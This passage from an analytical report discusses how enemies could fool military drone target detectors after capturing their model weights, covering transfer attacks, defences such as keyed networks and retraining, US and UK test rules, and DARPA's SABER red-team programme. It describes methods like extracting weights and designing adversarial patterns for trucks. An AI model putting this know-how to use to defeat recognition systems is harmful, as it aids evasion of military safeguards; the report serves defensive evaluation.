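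These are the best results for recovery after a leak, but Neo would be hard to use on a drone. Every picture has to pass through all the old networks. With seven leaked versions, an ImageNet classifier on a powerful desktop graphics card took 91 milliseconds per picture instead of 13. That is about 11 pictures a second, and a drone's computer would be slower. At 30 frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate would also mean an average of 1.5 false alarms every second. But a drone doesn't have to ignore the pictures Neo rejects. It could show them to an operator, since an object that looks designed to fool a leaked version of the detector is probably worth checking.

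Neo's owner also has to know which versions of the model have leaked. A ministry that can't tell could treat every retired version as stolen, but this would slow the filter.

### Different models on different drones

Instead of replacing one model with another over time, an owner could fly several at once. If a fleet uses m models in equal numbers and the enemy captures one, an attack that works with probability a on the captured model will succeed across the fleet at an average rate of

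a · [1/m + (1 − 1/m) · c]

With five models and a = 90%, the average would be 18% if nothing carried over. It would be 46% with the carry-over from the Gmail experiment, and 82% with the carry-over Shan and colleagues measured. In the last case, adding more models would barely help, because the average can't fall below c, which is 80%.

Researchers have tried to lower c by training models to respond differently to the same adversarial examples. Some methods penalise two models when their gradients point the same way, and others train each model on attacks designed on the others. Shan and colleagues adapted several such methods, deploying one model at a time and replacing it after each leak. On average, each method withstood fewer than two leaks, and the one that pushed gradients apart withstood fewer than one. The models were also less accurate, classifying 68% to 72% of normal ImageNet pictures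 correctly, compared with 79% for Neo's. Nasr and colleagues also pushed gradients apart, and found that this helped only until the attacker trained more surrogates by the same method.

Shumailov and colleagues instead build a different key into each network. During training, they penalise patterns of internal activity set by the key, so that normal pictures rarely produce them. An attack designed on one device may then trigger the penalised patterns on another, which raises an alarm. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) had proposed a similar scheme, explicitly citing Kerckhoffs, and suggested that a vendor could sell differently keyed versions to the mass market and to industry.

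On CIFAR-10, the strong attack still lowered the accuracy of a differently keyed network to 21%, but the alarm caught 95.5% of the altered pictures. A common multi-step attack with smaller changes lowered accuracy only to 61%, but the alarm caught almost none of the altered pictures. On a small network for handwritten digits, the alarm missed most attacks of every kind. The extra computing was only 0.6% to 7%, so a drone could handle it.

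Shumailov and colleagues add that the alarm can usually identify the device used to design the attack. This could be useful to an army. If a pattern on an enemy truck set off the alarm for drone 417, that would be strong evidence that the enemy has drone 417 in a laboratory.

### Secret choices at run time

A defender can also choose at random between several options each time the system runs, so that even someone who knows all the options can't tell which one is in use. Meng (2017), in *MagNet*, proposed such a defence and compared it to a cipher with many possible keys. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce normal pictures. It rejects a picture that an autoencoder reproduces badly. If the picture passes, the classifier receives the autoencoder's copy, which ideally no longer contains the attacker's changes. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random.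 In Meng's tests, accuracy under a strong attack was 0% when the attacker knew everything and 80% when the attacker didn't know the autoencoder.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, broke MagNet within months. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, without trying to find out which one the defender was using, and looked for changes to pictures that fooled all 32. They then tried the altered pictures on a defender with 16 different autoencoders. The pictures received the chosen wrong label 99% of the time for handwritten digits and 100% of the time for CIFAR-10. The changes had to be only 37% and 50% larger, respectively, than for an undefended network. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) then showed that attackers could defeat MagNet without knowing it was there.

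The comparison with ciphers fails because a nearly correct cipher key is useless, whereas an autoencoder that resembles the secret one makes a good surrogate. Adding more autoencoders doesn't help if they all learn to do the same thing from the same pictures.

Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, since it doesn't exist until the system runs. A captor who opens a drone won't find the random numbers the next drone will use. But the captor can read the range they come from and design a pattern that works on average over that range, just as attackers already allow for changes in angle and lighting.

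Later schemes use a secret key to scramble the input before it reaches the network. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, based their scheme on Kerckhoffs's principle and limited their claims to attackers who don't have the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) transforms blocks of an image, and the model's owner can change the key by retraining the model.

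Nasr and colleagues have the most convincing result of this kind. They first tried a weak secret, the exact positions of the bytes Magika reads from a file. Attackers who trained up to 4,096 networks, each with a different guess at the positions, got past it more than 90% of the time. The researchers then scrambled the bytes with one round of AES, a standard cipher, and trained the network on the scrambled data. An attacker with 512 surrogate networks, each trained with a different key, succeeded only 20% of the time even after changing 50 bytes. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

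If every drone had its own key and a network trained to match, a captor who had opened 512 drones would be roughly in the position of an attacker with 512 wrong keys. Losing one key would then reveal little about the rest, as Kerckhoffs wanted. But a drone has to carry its key, while Gmail's is stored on Google's servers, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with both the key and the weights could still succeed. The owner would also have to train and test a network for every drone, or at least for every small batch.

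It is also unclear whether strong scrambling would work on camera pictures. Even for identifying file types, additional rounds of AES made the network much less accurate, and Nasr and colleagues expect that accuracy could fall further on harder tasks. An image detector relies on edges and shapes that span neighbouring pixels, and scrambling destroys them. The Gmail result is promising for drones, but it will not be a solution until someone shows a keyed detector that finds trucks reliably.

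### How often would an owner have to retrain?

Suppose each version serves for V days, and the captor needs T days from the version's first flights to capture a drone, extract the model and produce a working attack. The captor then has an attack designed for the current version during a share of its service equal to

1 − T/V

or zero if T is longer than V. If V is 60 days and T is 20, the model is exposed for 40 of its 60 days, or two-thirds of its service. To reduce that to a fifth, the owner would have to field a new version every 25 days.

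This assumes that old attacks stop working on the day of the update. If they carry over at rate c, the average success rate over a version's service is

a · [1 − (T/V) · (1 − c)]

when T is shorter than V, and a · c when it is longer. The table takes T as 20 days and a as 90%, and assumes that the captor obtains every version and that carry-over doesn't fade over several updates.

| Each version serves | No carry-over | c = 0.39 (Gmail, new random seed) | c = 0.89 (Shan and colleagues) |
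|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 60 days | 60% | 72% | 87% |
| 25 days | 18% | 46% | 82% |
| 10 days | 0% | 35% | 80% |

With a carry-over of 0.89, an owner who retrains every ten days does a lot of work for very little gain. How much the new version differs from the old one matters more than how soon it is ready. Both carry-over figures come from digital attacks on classifiers, and nobody has published one for patterns on real vehicles.

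Frequent updates also give the enemy less chance to capture each version, because each one makes fewer flights. With ten sorties a day and one readable loss per 1,000 sorties, the enemy has a 45% chance of capturing a version that serves for 60 days, but only about 10% for one that serves for ten. A heavily used fleet loses most of this benefit, because at 100 sorties a day the chance is already 63% after ten days.

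#### Documented update times

The best-documented military example is Project AMMO, which updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. The US Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, runs it with the Navy. Taylor (2024), in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*, reports the DIU director saying that operators used to take the software out of the vehicle and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the new tools cut update times to a few days at an exercise in autumn 2023, a reduction of 97%.

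Domino Data Lab, one of the contractors, gives slightly different figures in *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*. It says retraining fell from 12 months to six days and installation on the vehicles from six months to six days. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* reports that the Navy signed a $99.7 million contract with the company in 2026 so that minesweeping drones can learn about unfamiliar mines in days.

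If a drone programme could match those times, a new version every 25 days would be realistic. But AMMO's times are for teaching a model about new objects. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* lists "adversarial activity" among the reasons for quick redeployment, but the published figures measure how fast the Navy can update a model, not whether an attack on the old version fails on the new one. Ukraine probably has more experience with rapid updates under fire than anyone, but it has published no comparable times, and Brave1 declined to give RFE/RL any specifics.

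#### Testing the new version

The owner also has to test each new version before trusting it, because the old weights' scores may not carry over, with or without an attack. Retraining on striped trucks, for example, might make the detector worse at finding plain ones, or more likely to mistake a civilian lorry for a military one.

The most useful additional test is to design attacks on the old version, try them on the new one and measure c directly. This takes little effort because the owner has both versions. Testers should include attacks designed on all earlier versions together, since a captor may have several. If c turns out to be 0.9, the owner knows before fielding the update that it won't undo much of the damage from the leak.

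Physical tests take longer, because someone has to print patterns, paint vehicles and fly drones over them in different weather. If testing takes 25 days, a ministry could still field a version every ten days by testing two or three at once, but each would reach the front at least 25 days after its training ended. An unexpected leak would cause a similar delay unless a tested replacement was ready. The new file then has to reach every drone, including those already in crates near the front, because any drone not updated still uses the stolen model.

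## What do current rules and test programmes require?

Official test rules in the United States and Britain call for military buyers to consider deliberate attacks on AI. But the main published provisions don't specify how much the simulated enemy should know about the model, or whether it may have a copy taken from a captured drone. A buyer could probably satisfy the provisions as written with either a white-box or a black-box test.

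The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of AI, which put a system in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests, which examine whether it survives enemy action and destroys its targets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to all British defence projects that include AI. The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) are provisions on AI security that became law in December 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence policy law.

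| Document | What the attacker knows about the model | Loss of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, test manual | Requires "evasion" and "extraction" tests, but sets no level of knowledge | Not mentioned |
| US Congress, section 1512 | Requires a policy that addresses "model extraction" and testing, but sets no level | Not mentioned |
| US Congress, section 1513 | Nothing on attackers in tests | Covers "theft" of AI systems, but doesn't mention loss in battle |
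| UK Ministry of Defence, security and assurance rules | Require analysis of misleading inputs, but set no level | Not mentioned |

### The Air Force study of 2023

An earlier US study took a clearer position on access, favouring secrecy. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report on testing Air Force AI, found that attacks requiring "unimpeded access to an underlying AI model" were "unlikely to be practical" against deployed systems with the usual protections.

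Later in the same chapter, the committee accepted that such attacks might still succeed if the attacker designs them on a more accessible model and then transfers them. This concession considerably weakens its finding.

It mostly recommended protections for computer networks, such as "zero trust", which requires every user and device to keep proving its identity. This makes it harder to steal a model from a server. If an enemy captures a drone and takes it to a laboratory, encryption may still protect the drone's files, but nobody is monitoring it for suspicious logins.

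The committee proposed two scenarios for red teams, the groups that play the enemy in a test. In one, the enemy relies on camouflage, concealment and denial, without breaking into any computers. In the other, it tries to break into computers and then attacks the AI. Neither includes an enemy who picks up a drone that failed to explode.

The National Academies also suggested considering "battle reserve" models, presumably versions that the owner holds back until they are needed. An enemy can't capture a reserve model before it has flown, but if it shares most of its training with the model in service, many attacks developed against the model in service may also work on it, as they did between the retrained classifiers of Shan and colleagues.

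### The US test manual

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and concentrates on supervised learning, the method used to train most detectors. It requires live-fire testing to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". The glossary defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, which includes putting a printed sheet on a truck to fool a detector. But an enemy can attempt evasion with or without the model's weights, so the requirement doesn't settle whether testers should have them.

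The glossary defines "extraction" as retrieving "specific information or features from data using AI techniques". Read literally, that describes a task AI performs, such as finding names in a document, rather than an attack that steals the model. The definition is probably a drafting mistake, since the word appears in a list of attacks, but a contractor could use it to argue that testers don't have to try reading the weights from a drone.

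The manual makes white-box testing practical. Programme managers must make trained models available to the test team, and the test organisations help shape contracts that give them access to architectures and "trained parameters" (the weights). The stated purpose of this access is to check the developer's performance results. The manual contains no instruction to design attacks with the weights, but testers who wanted to do so would often already have access to them.

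Testers must also keep an independent set of test data that the developer never sees, so that the developer can't tune the model to the test. The manual has no similar rule for surrogate models, so a developer who knows which ones the testers will use could train the model to resist attacks built on them, as PubDef does.

Testing continues after the system enters service. The programme's plans must include criteria for retesting the system and identify results that need checking because of the "rapidly changing threat environment". A programme could make the loss of an intact drone one of those criteria, though the manual doesn't require it. Testers must also support ways to return to "prior versions or safer modes" if the system performs badly. Using an earlier version makes sense for a software fault, but if an enemy's pattern is causing the problem, that version may be the one the enemy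 captured.

A broader rule, Directive 3000.09, may already cover capture. The National Academies quote this US policy on autonomous weapons as calling for testing in "realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". Since an adversary can take a drone apart, a strict tester could insist on assuming it, while a lenient one could limit "adversary action" to jamming and camouflage. The manual refers testers to other manuals for survivability procedures, and those manuals or a programme's classified plans may describe the threat more fully.

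The manual appears to remain in force. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, shows no replacement for the manual's parent instruction up to April 2026. But in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office that issued the manual to eliminate functions that the law doesn't require and to cut its civilian staff, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a letter from GAO, Congress's audit agency.

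The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. It lists models' sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons test results are hard to generalise. The guidebook is advisory and doesn't require programmes to assume any particular level of attacker access.

### US laws on stolen models

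Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must include standards for testing and cover threats such as model extraction, tampering, and prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are ways to manipulate language models. Deceptive images aren't on the list of threats, although the list isn't exhaustive. The law also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on how well the department's AI security practices work.

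Section 1513 deals more directly with weights. It requires a security framework for the department's AI, which must cover "numerical parameters (including model weights)". This is an improvement on the department's older anti-tamper directive, which doesn't mention weights. But the resulting contract rules apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the technology. They could require a vendor to secure its servers without specifying what testers should assume after a drone comes down behind enemy lines.

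The law also gives priority to the "most highly capable" AI systems, which may interest hackers most. A five-megabyte truck detector might rank far below a large language model on that scale, even though the detector would be much more useful to an enemy truck crew. But US Congress requires security in proportion to the risk from theft or tampering. Officials would need a white-box test to apply that standard to a drone and to decide how much to spend on anti-tamper protection.

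More rules are likely to follow. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports the release of another testing manual, which covers cyber threats during development. The House Armed Services Committee's proposals for the 2027 defence act include a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and the capture of a detector would be an obvious incident to report.

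### British and European guidance

JSP 936 requires project teams to analyse the chance that an adversary will cause an incorrect output through "a misleading input". They must also check how the AI behaves outside the conditions it was designed for, which may include conditions an adversary has created. JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, that the confidence they seek match the risk, so the teams have to decide how capable an enemy to simulate.

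Several other provisions could support a more demanding test:

- A model developed with classified data must have at least the same classification as the data. Britain therefore already treats some weights as secret, yet a drone that carries such a model takes classified material into enemy territory on every sortie.
- Before a team reuses an existing model, the person responsible for the risk must understand its known errors and weaknesses. If a vendor has adapted a public detector, published attacks on that detector would be a sensible place to start.
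- After an update, testers must check both old and new behaviour. They could try attacks designed on the old version at the same time.

The UK Ministry of Defence describes the document as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. A second part gives more detailed guidance, but it isn't available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page produced with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory.

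Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published a framework for describing attacks on machine learning. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* reports that the centre wants to create a common language for discussing threats. This could help a buyer write a clearer contract, but the buyer would still have to decide which attacker the contract should cover.

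An annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* treats adversarial attacks as a security risk that can compromise deep learning. It comes from a working group and doesn't set an acceptance standard for national ministries. Allies could therefore buy the same drone and test it against very different assumed enemies, although the British Ministry of Defence calls it "vital" for NATO members to share a common approach to AI.

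### SABER

The most relevant US programme is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, announced it in March 2025. The aim is to build a red team that can attack military AI under realistic conditions, and to develop tools and methods that others can reuse.

*SABER*, DARPA's summary page for the programme, states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It concludes that the risks to battlefield systems are largely unknown, not that they are small. Xie and colleagues did fool three commercial drones in flight with an umbrella, but those drones were following people at short range, not targeting vehicles in a war.

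DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), criticises earlier research for often assuming that attackers already have the model's weights and full control over its input. Eykholt and colleagues made much the same criticism of civilian studies. In response, DARPA requires the red team to gain access to the system and deliver the attack to a moving machine.

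Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, told potential contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that the department lacked adequate tools for such red teams, suitable test grounds, and proper guidelines for certifying them. The test manual had made evasion tests compulsory only three months earlier, so by his account the department was requiring tests that it wasn't yet equipped to run well in the field.

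#### The machines and the tools

SABER has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments of about a week. The first exercise uses an autonomous ground vehicle that has to cross terrain to reach a destination. It will probably carry optical and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar. The red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed.

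The second exercise uses rotary-wing drones, which probably have only optical and thermal cameras. They are meant to finish a reconnaissance or strike mission autonomously after jamming has cut off the human operator, and the red team tries to make those missions fail. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) suggests that contractors assume "small" recognition models on board, so the drones should be fairly similar to the truck hunter. The red team will have to consider several sensors at once.

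Existing military research teams supply the machines, contractors develop the attacks, and a government team carries them out. DARPA groups the tools into four types:

| Type of tool | Examples of use |
|---|---|
| Physical | Print patches on glare-resistant material, or project light onto a scene |
| Adversarial AI | Calculate patterns that make the model err, including with little knowledge of it |
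| Cyber | Break into a database to corrupt training data, or extract or alter the model's weights |
| Electronic warfare | Disturb the sensors with emissions |

The red team can combine these tools. It could use a cyber attack to copy the weights from a vehicle, use them to design a patch, then print the patch and place it on the route. DARPA explicitly allows the team to extract weights to improve a later attack. It doesn't allow the team to take over the steering without attacking the AI, because that would test ordinary computer security.

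None of DARPA's examples involves a captured vehicle, but it states that "all methods of access are in scope". Weights copied over a network are also as useful for designing an adversarial patch as weights copied from wreckage.

#### Different levels of access

The most important part of SABER for acceptance testing is that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the target system "to examine the impact of different access levels". DARPA lists four levels (white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box) but doesn't define them in its answers. A hidden-box attacker presumably can't even query the model, like a truck crew that sees the drone only when it attacks.

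This comparison would test the claim that an attacker without the weights is much weaker than one with them. Most existing measurements come from image files, but SABER could measure the gap on a real drone with a moving camera in changing light.

A fair comparison of white-box and black-box attacks has to keep everything else the same. The red team's tools should improve during each exercise, so a white-box trial in the ninth month can't be compared directly with a black-box trial in the third. The comparison also needs enough flights. If drones completed 60% of their missions under black-box attack and 40% under white-box attack, the team would need about 100 flights with each type of attack for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 80% and 30%, about 15 flights with each would be enough.

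The black-box results will also depend on the surrogates. DARPA told contractors that the government might provide a surrogate system but that they should be ready to use their own. If those surrogates are poor, the experiment will make secrecy look more valuable than it is.

It isn't entirely clear how the white-box trials will work. In its call for proposals, DARPA ruled out handing over any model weights before an attack, but in later answers it promised white-box access. It may have changed the plan, or it may count a trial as white-box once the red team has extracted the weights itself. Giving the team the weights would show how much they help an attacker, while making the team extract them would also test how well the owner has protected them.

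#### What the score leaves out

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with this formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The θ values are the weights given to these terms, and they add up to one. A higher score means a better attack. The goal is for the next three experiments to score 10%, 20% and 40% higher than the first.

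A buyer shouldn't rely on this score alone. Suppose, for example, that drones normally complete 80% of their missions and the θ values are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost.

| Red team | Missions completed | P | T | C | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no weights | 60% | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Receives the weights | 32% | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| Has to extract the weights | 32% | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

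The team that extracts the weights gets the lowest score, even though its attack prevents far more missions than the attack without weights. This is because the formula assigns the whole cost of extraction to one attack, whereas in a war a captor would incur it only once for the whole fleet. P is therefore more informative than the combined score for an acceptance decision. In this example, keeping the weights secret saves 28 missions out of every 100.

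#### Cooperative and adversarial tests

The Pentagon's cybersecurity testing is a precedent for using more than one level of access. According to Bastian, testers first work with the system's owners to find weaknesses, in a "cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment", and then act as an enemy would, in an "adversarial assessment". Bastian wants a similar sequence for AI.

A white-box test fits the cooperative stage, where the developer can hand over the model and explain how it works. A red team that starts with little information fits the adversarial stage. If the red team's attacks fail, the buyer still knows from the white-box test what could happen once an enemy gets the weights.

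#### Timetable and publication

DARPA planned to start the 24-month programme in early November 2025. On that timetable, the ground exercise would run from March to November 2026 and the drone exercise from December 2026 to August 2027, so the results most relevant to drones are still to come. Contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything, and much of the work is classified, so the public may never see the full comparison between access levels.

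DARPA hopes to pass its methods on to the organisations that test weapons, including the Pentagon's operational test office, which wrote the test manual.

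## Should acceptance presume that the adversary will hold the weights?

The published rules don't specify how much the simulated enemy knows, so each buyer has to decide. A buyer who presumes capture gives the testers the weights and judges the drone by what they can do with them. Without publishing the weights or guarding them less carefully, the buyer can then learn how the drone would perform if secrecy failed.

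### The case for the presumption

The best-known supporters of this presumption are Carlini and colleagues, who apply Kerckhoffs's rule to neural networks. But they were advising researchers who propose new defences, and they accept that the purpose of an evaluation affects its method. Someone protecting a spam filter from people who can't reach the model needs a very different evaluation from someone measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car. So the case for applying the rule to drones must rest on facts about drones.

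A ministry accepts a drone once and may then fly it for years. The enemy may have no copy of the model on the day of the acceptance test but could get one later, while the test result still has to hold. This is a weaker reason to presume that the enemy will hold the weights if the ministry replaces the model every two months and tests each version separately, because each result then has to hold for only two months.

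The owner also can't take back a copied file, and wrongly relying on secrecy is harder to correct than wrongly presuming a leak. If a ministry presumes a leak that never happens, it can later install a less hardened and more accurate model. If it wrongly relies on secrecy, it has to develop, test and distribute a resistant model while enemy trucks are already getting past its drones. But rejecting a drone can also do permanent harm, because soldiers can't later stop the trucks that get through while they wait another year for a better one.

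A white-box test also removes the need to guess which surrogates the enemy will use, though its result still depends on the tester's skill. Carlini and colleagues warn that standard attacks with default settings are not enough, because researchers tuned them against older defences. Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without making the model any harder to fool, so a careless white-box test can overstate the model's robustness. The tester has to study the specific drone and design attacks for it.

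Searching for the worst case can also reveal rare faults that occur without an enemy. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but a deliberate search may find one quickly.

### Do real attackers bother?

The main objection is that most opponents use easier methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had mostly used simple tricks, such as restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping the picture (20). The researchers think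 it unlikely that anyone used gradients to compute these changes, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

Work on other systems supports the same conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, says that real attackers don't have white-box access and that most defences against gradient attacks impose a heavy burden for little benefit. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that an attacker who has already broken into a system can often do more by attacking the AI's software and data than by calculating adversarial inputs.

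Unlike a drone's captor, the phishers couldn't inspect the detector. To see its verdict on their page, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist. Breaking into the captured drone, though, gives the captor no access to the drones still flying. If those drones have no radio link, the enemy can reach their software mainly through their sensors, for example with a pattern on a truck.

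Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to compare the attacker's costs with the benefits. For a large army, the benefits of computing gradients could exceed the cost. In an invented example, a laboratory spends $2 million on extracting a model and designing a paint scheme for 4,000 trucks. The work costs $500 per truck, and the army may have planned to repaint them anyway. If a truck costs $100,000, saving 20 trucks would recover the $2 million.

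Raff, Benaroch and Farris make the fullest economic case against hardening in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They call white-box attacks impractical against the average company, because an intruder with that much access probably has easier ways to do harm. But they make exceptions for software that users can take apart and for governments, whose opponents include other states. In one of their cases, people reverse-engineered the antivirus program Cylance and found text that made its detector accept malicious files. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in that case. A military drone fits both exceptions, so their argument gives little support to a ministry that wants to skip the white-box test.

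A survey of 271 practitioners, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, supports a similar compromise. It found that researchers often give the attacker more information than is usually available in practice, but that every threat model it examined applies to some real systems.

The objection is right that an acceptance test needs more than a gradient attack, since the enemy will probably try nets, tyres and striped paint first.

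### Would the white-box test reject good drones?

A ministry that insisted on good white-box results might buy nothing. Eykholt and colleagues complain that researchers expect a defence to secure an isolated model almost perfectly, even though real models are parts of larger systems. All 31 defences they examined in a widely used IBM toolbox either filtered the model's inputs or changed how the model handled them. A drone may have other protection, such as a second camera, a memory of earlier detections or an operator watching the video.

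The ministry can include these protections by deciding separately what the attacker knows and what the attacker can do. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the term "white-box" and stating what the attacker knows about each component. The testers could have the weights, the tracking software and everything else on board, but still have to fool a flying drone with something a crew can attach to a truck.

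Carlini and colleagues agree that the usual laboratory limit, a slight change to every pixel, poorly matches real threats, but they say a model that fails under that limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems too strong for drones, because the patches on the Jeep that Zhang and colleagues filmed worked digitally but failed outdoors beyond a short distance. A white-box score based only on image files could therefore lead a ministry to reject a drone that works well in the field.

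Buyers who choose a white-box test still have to set the pass mark. A drone that an enemy with the weights can fool 80% of the time may be worth buying if it will destroy many trucks before the enemy gets the weights, or if the only alternative is no drone.

### How much accuracy is robustness worth?

Raff and colleagues calculate when hardening is worth the ordinary accuracy it costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by hardening, and p the share of inputs that carry an attack. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models are equally good when

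z = p · A

For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, which keeps the hardened model above 94.05%. This calculation already favours hardening, because Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the hardened one. They also leave out the cost of training at this stage.

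In a war, however, the enemy chooses p. A bank may see attacks on 1% of transactions, but an army could paint most of its trucks within months. It might also protect its most valuable vehicles first. If missing a patterned vehicle costs k times as much as missing a plain one, the break-even loss becomes

z = k · p · A / (1 − p + k · p)

With k = 10, the model in the example could lose 8.7 points of accuracy instead of 0.95.

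A ministry can replace the assumption of perfect hardening with measured results. In the ImageNet tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, the strongest transfer attack cut an ordinary model's accuracy from 80% to 0%, and a hardened model's from 63% to 36%. The two models have the same overall accuracy when

80(1 − p) = 63(1 − p) + 36p

which gives p of about 32%. The ordinary model is better while the enemy attacks fewer than a third of the pictures, and the hardened one is better above that. An attacker with the weights would probably reduce the 36% further, which would raise the threshold. A ministry could also have both models tested, fly the accurate one first and switch when enough patterned trucks appear. This avoids losing accuracy before the enemy attacks, but the ministry has to notice the change in time.

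### Swire's model of useful secrecy

Computer security experts often say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a 2004 article in which the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain when each is right. Swire compares how much disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. In a typical military setting, disclosure helps attackers more, because the defenders already know who their own people are and can order them to make improvements.

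Secrecy also works best against a first attack. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft of the theory, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but others will walk around the pit if they see it happen or if the trespasser survives and tells them. Swire (2004), in *RE*, a reply to critics on a security mailing list, explains that computer security is often different because attackers try many times, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they have learned.

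For a target-recognition model, the attackers are the people trying to hide trucks from it:

| System | Attempts against the same model | What the enemy learns | Value of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use munition, held back for one surprise strike | Few, almost all at once | Little before the strike is over | High |
| Mass-produced drone | Thousands, over months or years | A great deal from one intact computer | Low once the enemy can read or run the model |
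| Model on a server that never leaves the base | Possibly many | Little, because it rarely sees the results | High until someone copies the file |

The munition is the closest to Swire's pit because, if it works, it destroys its own computer and often the people who might have reported what happened. But if an army fires the same type of missile for two years, the munition belongs with the mass-produced drone. Each missile flies only once, but the adversary gets thousands of attempts against the same weights, and one dud may be enough to reveal them.

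For the drone, all three of Swire's conditions favour the enemy. The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire's comparison with physical defences, arguing that an attacker can run a program as often as necessary and needs only one copy. Swire replied that this isn't possible when the program runs on someone else's computer (exchange preserved in Aitel, 2004, *Re*). Swire's reply applies to the server, but an enemy with a captured drone on a bench can do what Aitel described.

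An enemy can still make many attempts against a model on a server, for example by parking differently painted trucks under a surveillance aircraft every day, but it doesn't see the detector's answers. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems "invisible" because outsiders may not know whether, when or why their input had an effect. If a strike follows two days later, the enemy can't easily tell whether the software or an informer found the truck.

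Swire's model ranks quantities as high or low rather than giving them numbers, so Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* calls it "semi-mathematical". One of these quantities is L, the amount an attacker learns from each attempt. L is the hardest to judge for a locked drone because it depends on how well the lock works.

Swire suggests that defenders can restore the conditions of a first attack by moving the pits, as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. For a drone, this means replacing the model. But an attack that worked on the old model often works on a retrained one, so replacing the model may do little to restore those conditions.

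### How long does the secret have to last?

Suppose a drone serves for 24 months. Attacks designed on surrogates succeed 20% of the time, and attacks designed with the weights succeed 80% of the time. If the enemy has a working white-box attack for the last 18 months, the average success rate is

(6 × 20% + 18 × 80%) / 24 = 65%

A ministry that accepted the drone on its black-box score expected 20%, so its estimate was too low by a factor of more than three. In general, if b is the success rate without the weights, w the rate with them, E the months of exposure and S the months of service, the average is

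b + (w − b) · E/S

In this example, each month of exposure adds 2.5 percentage points.

| Months of exposure, out of 24 | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 6 | 35% |
| 12 | 50% |
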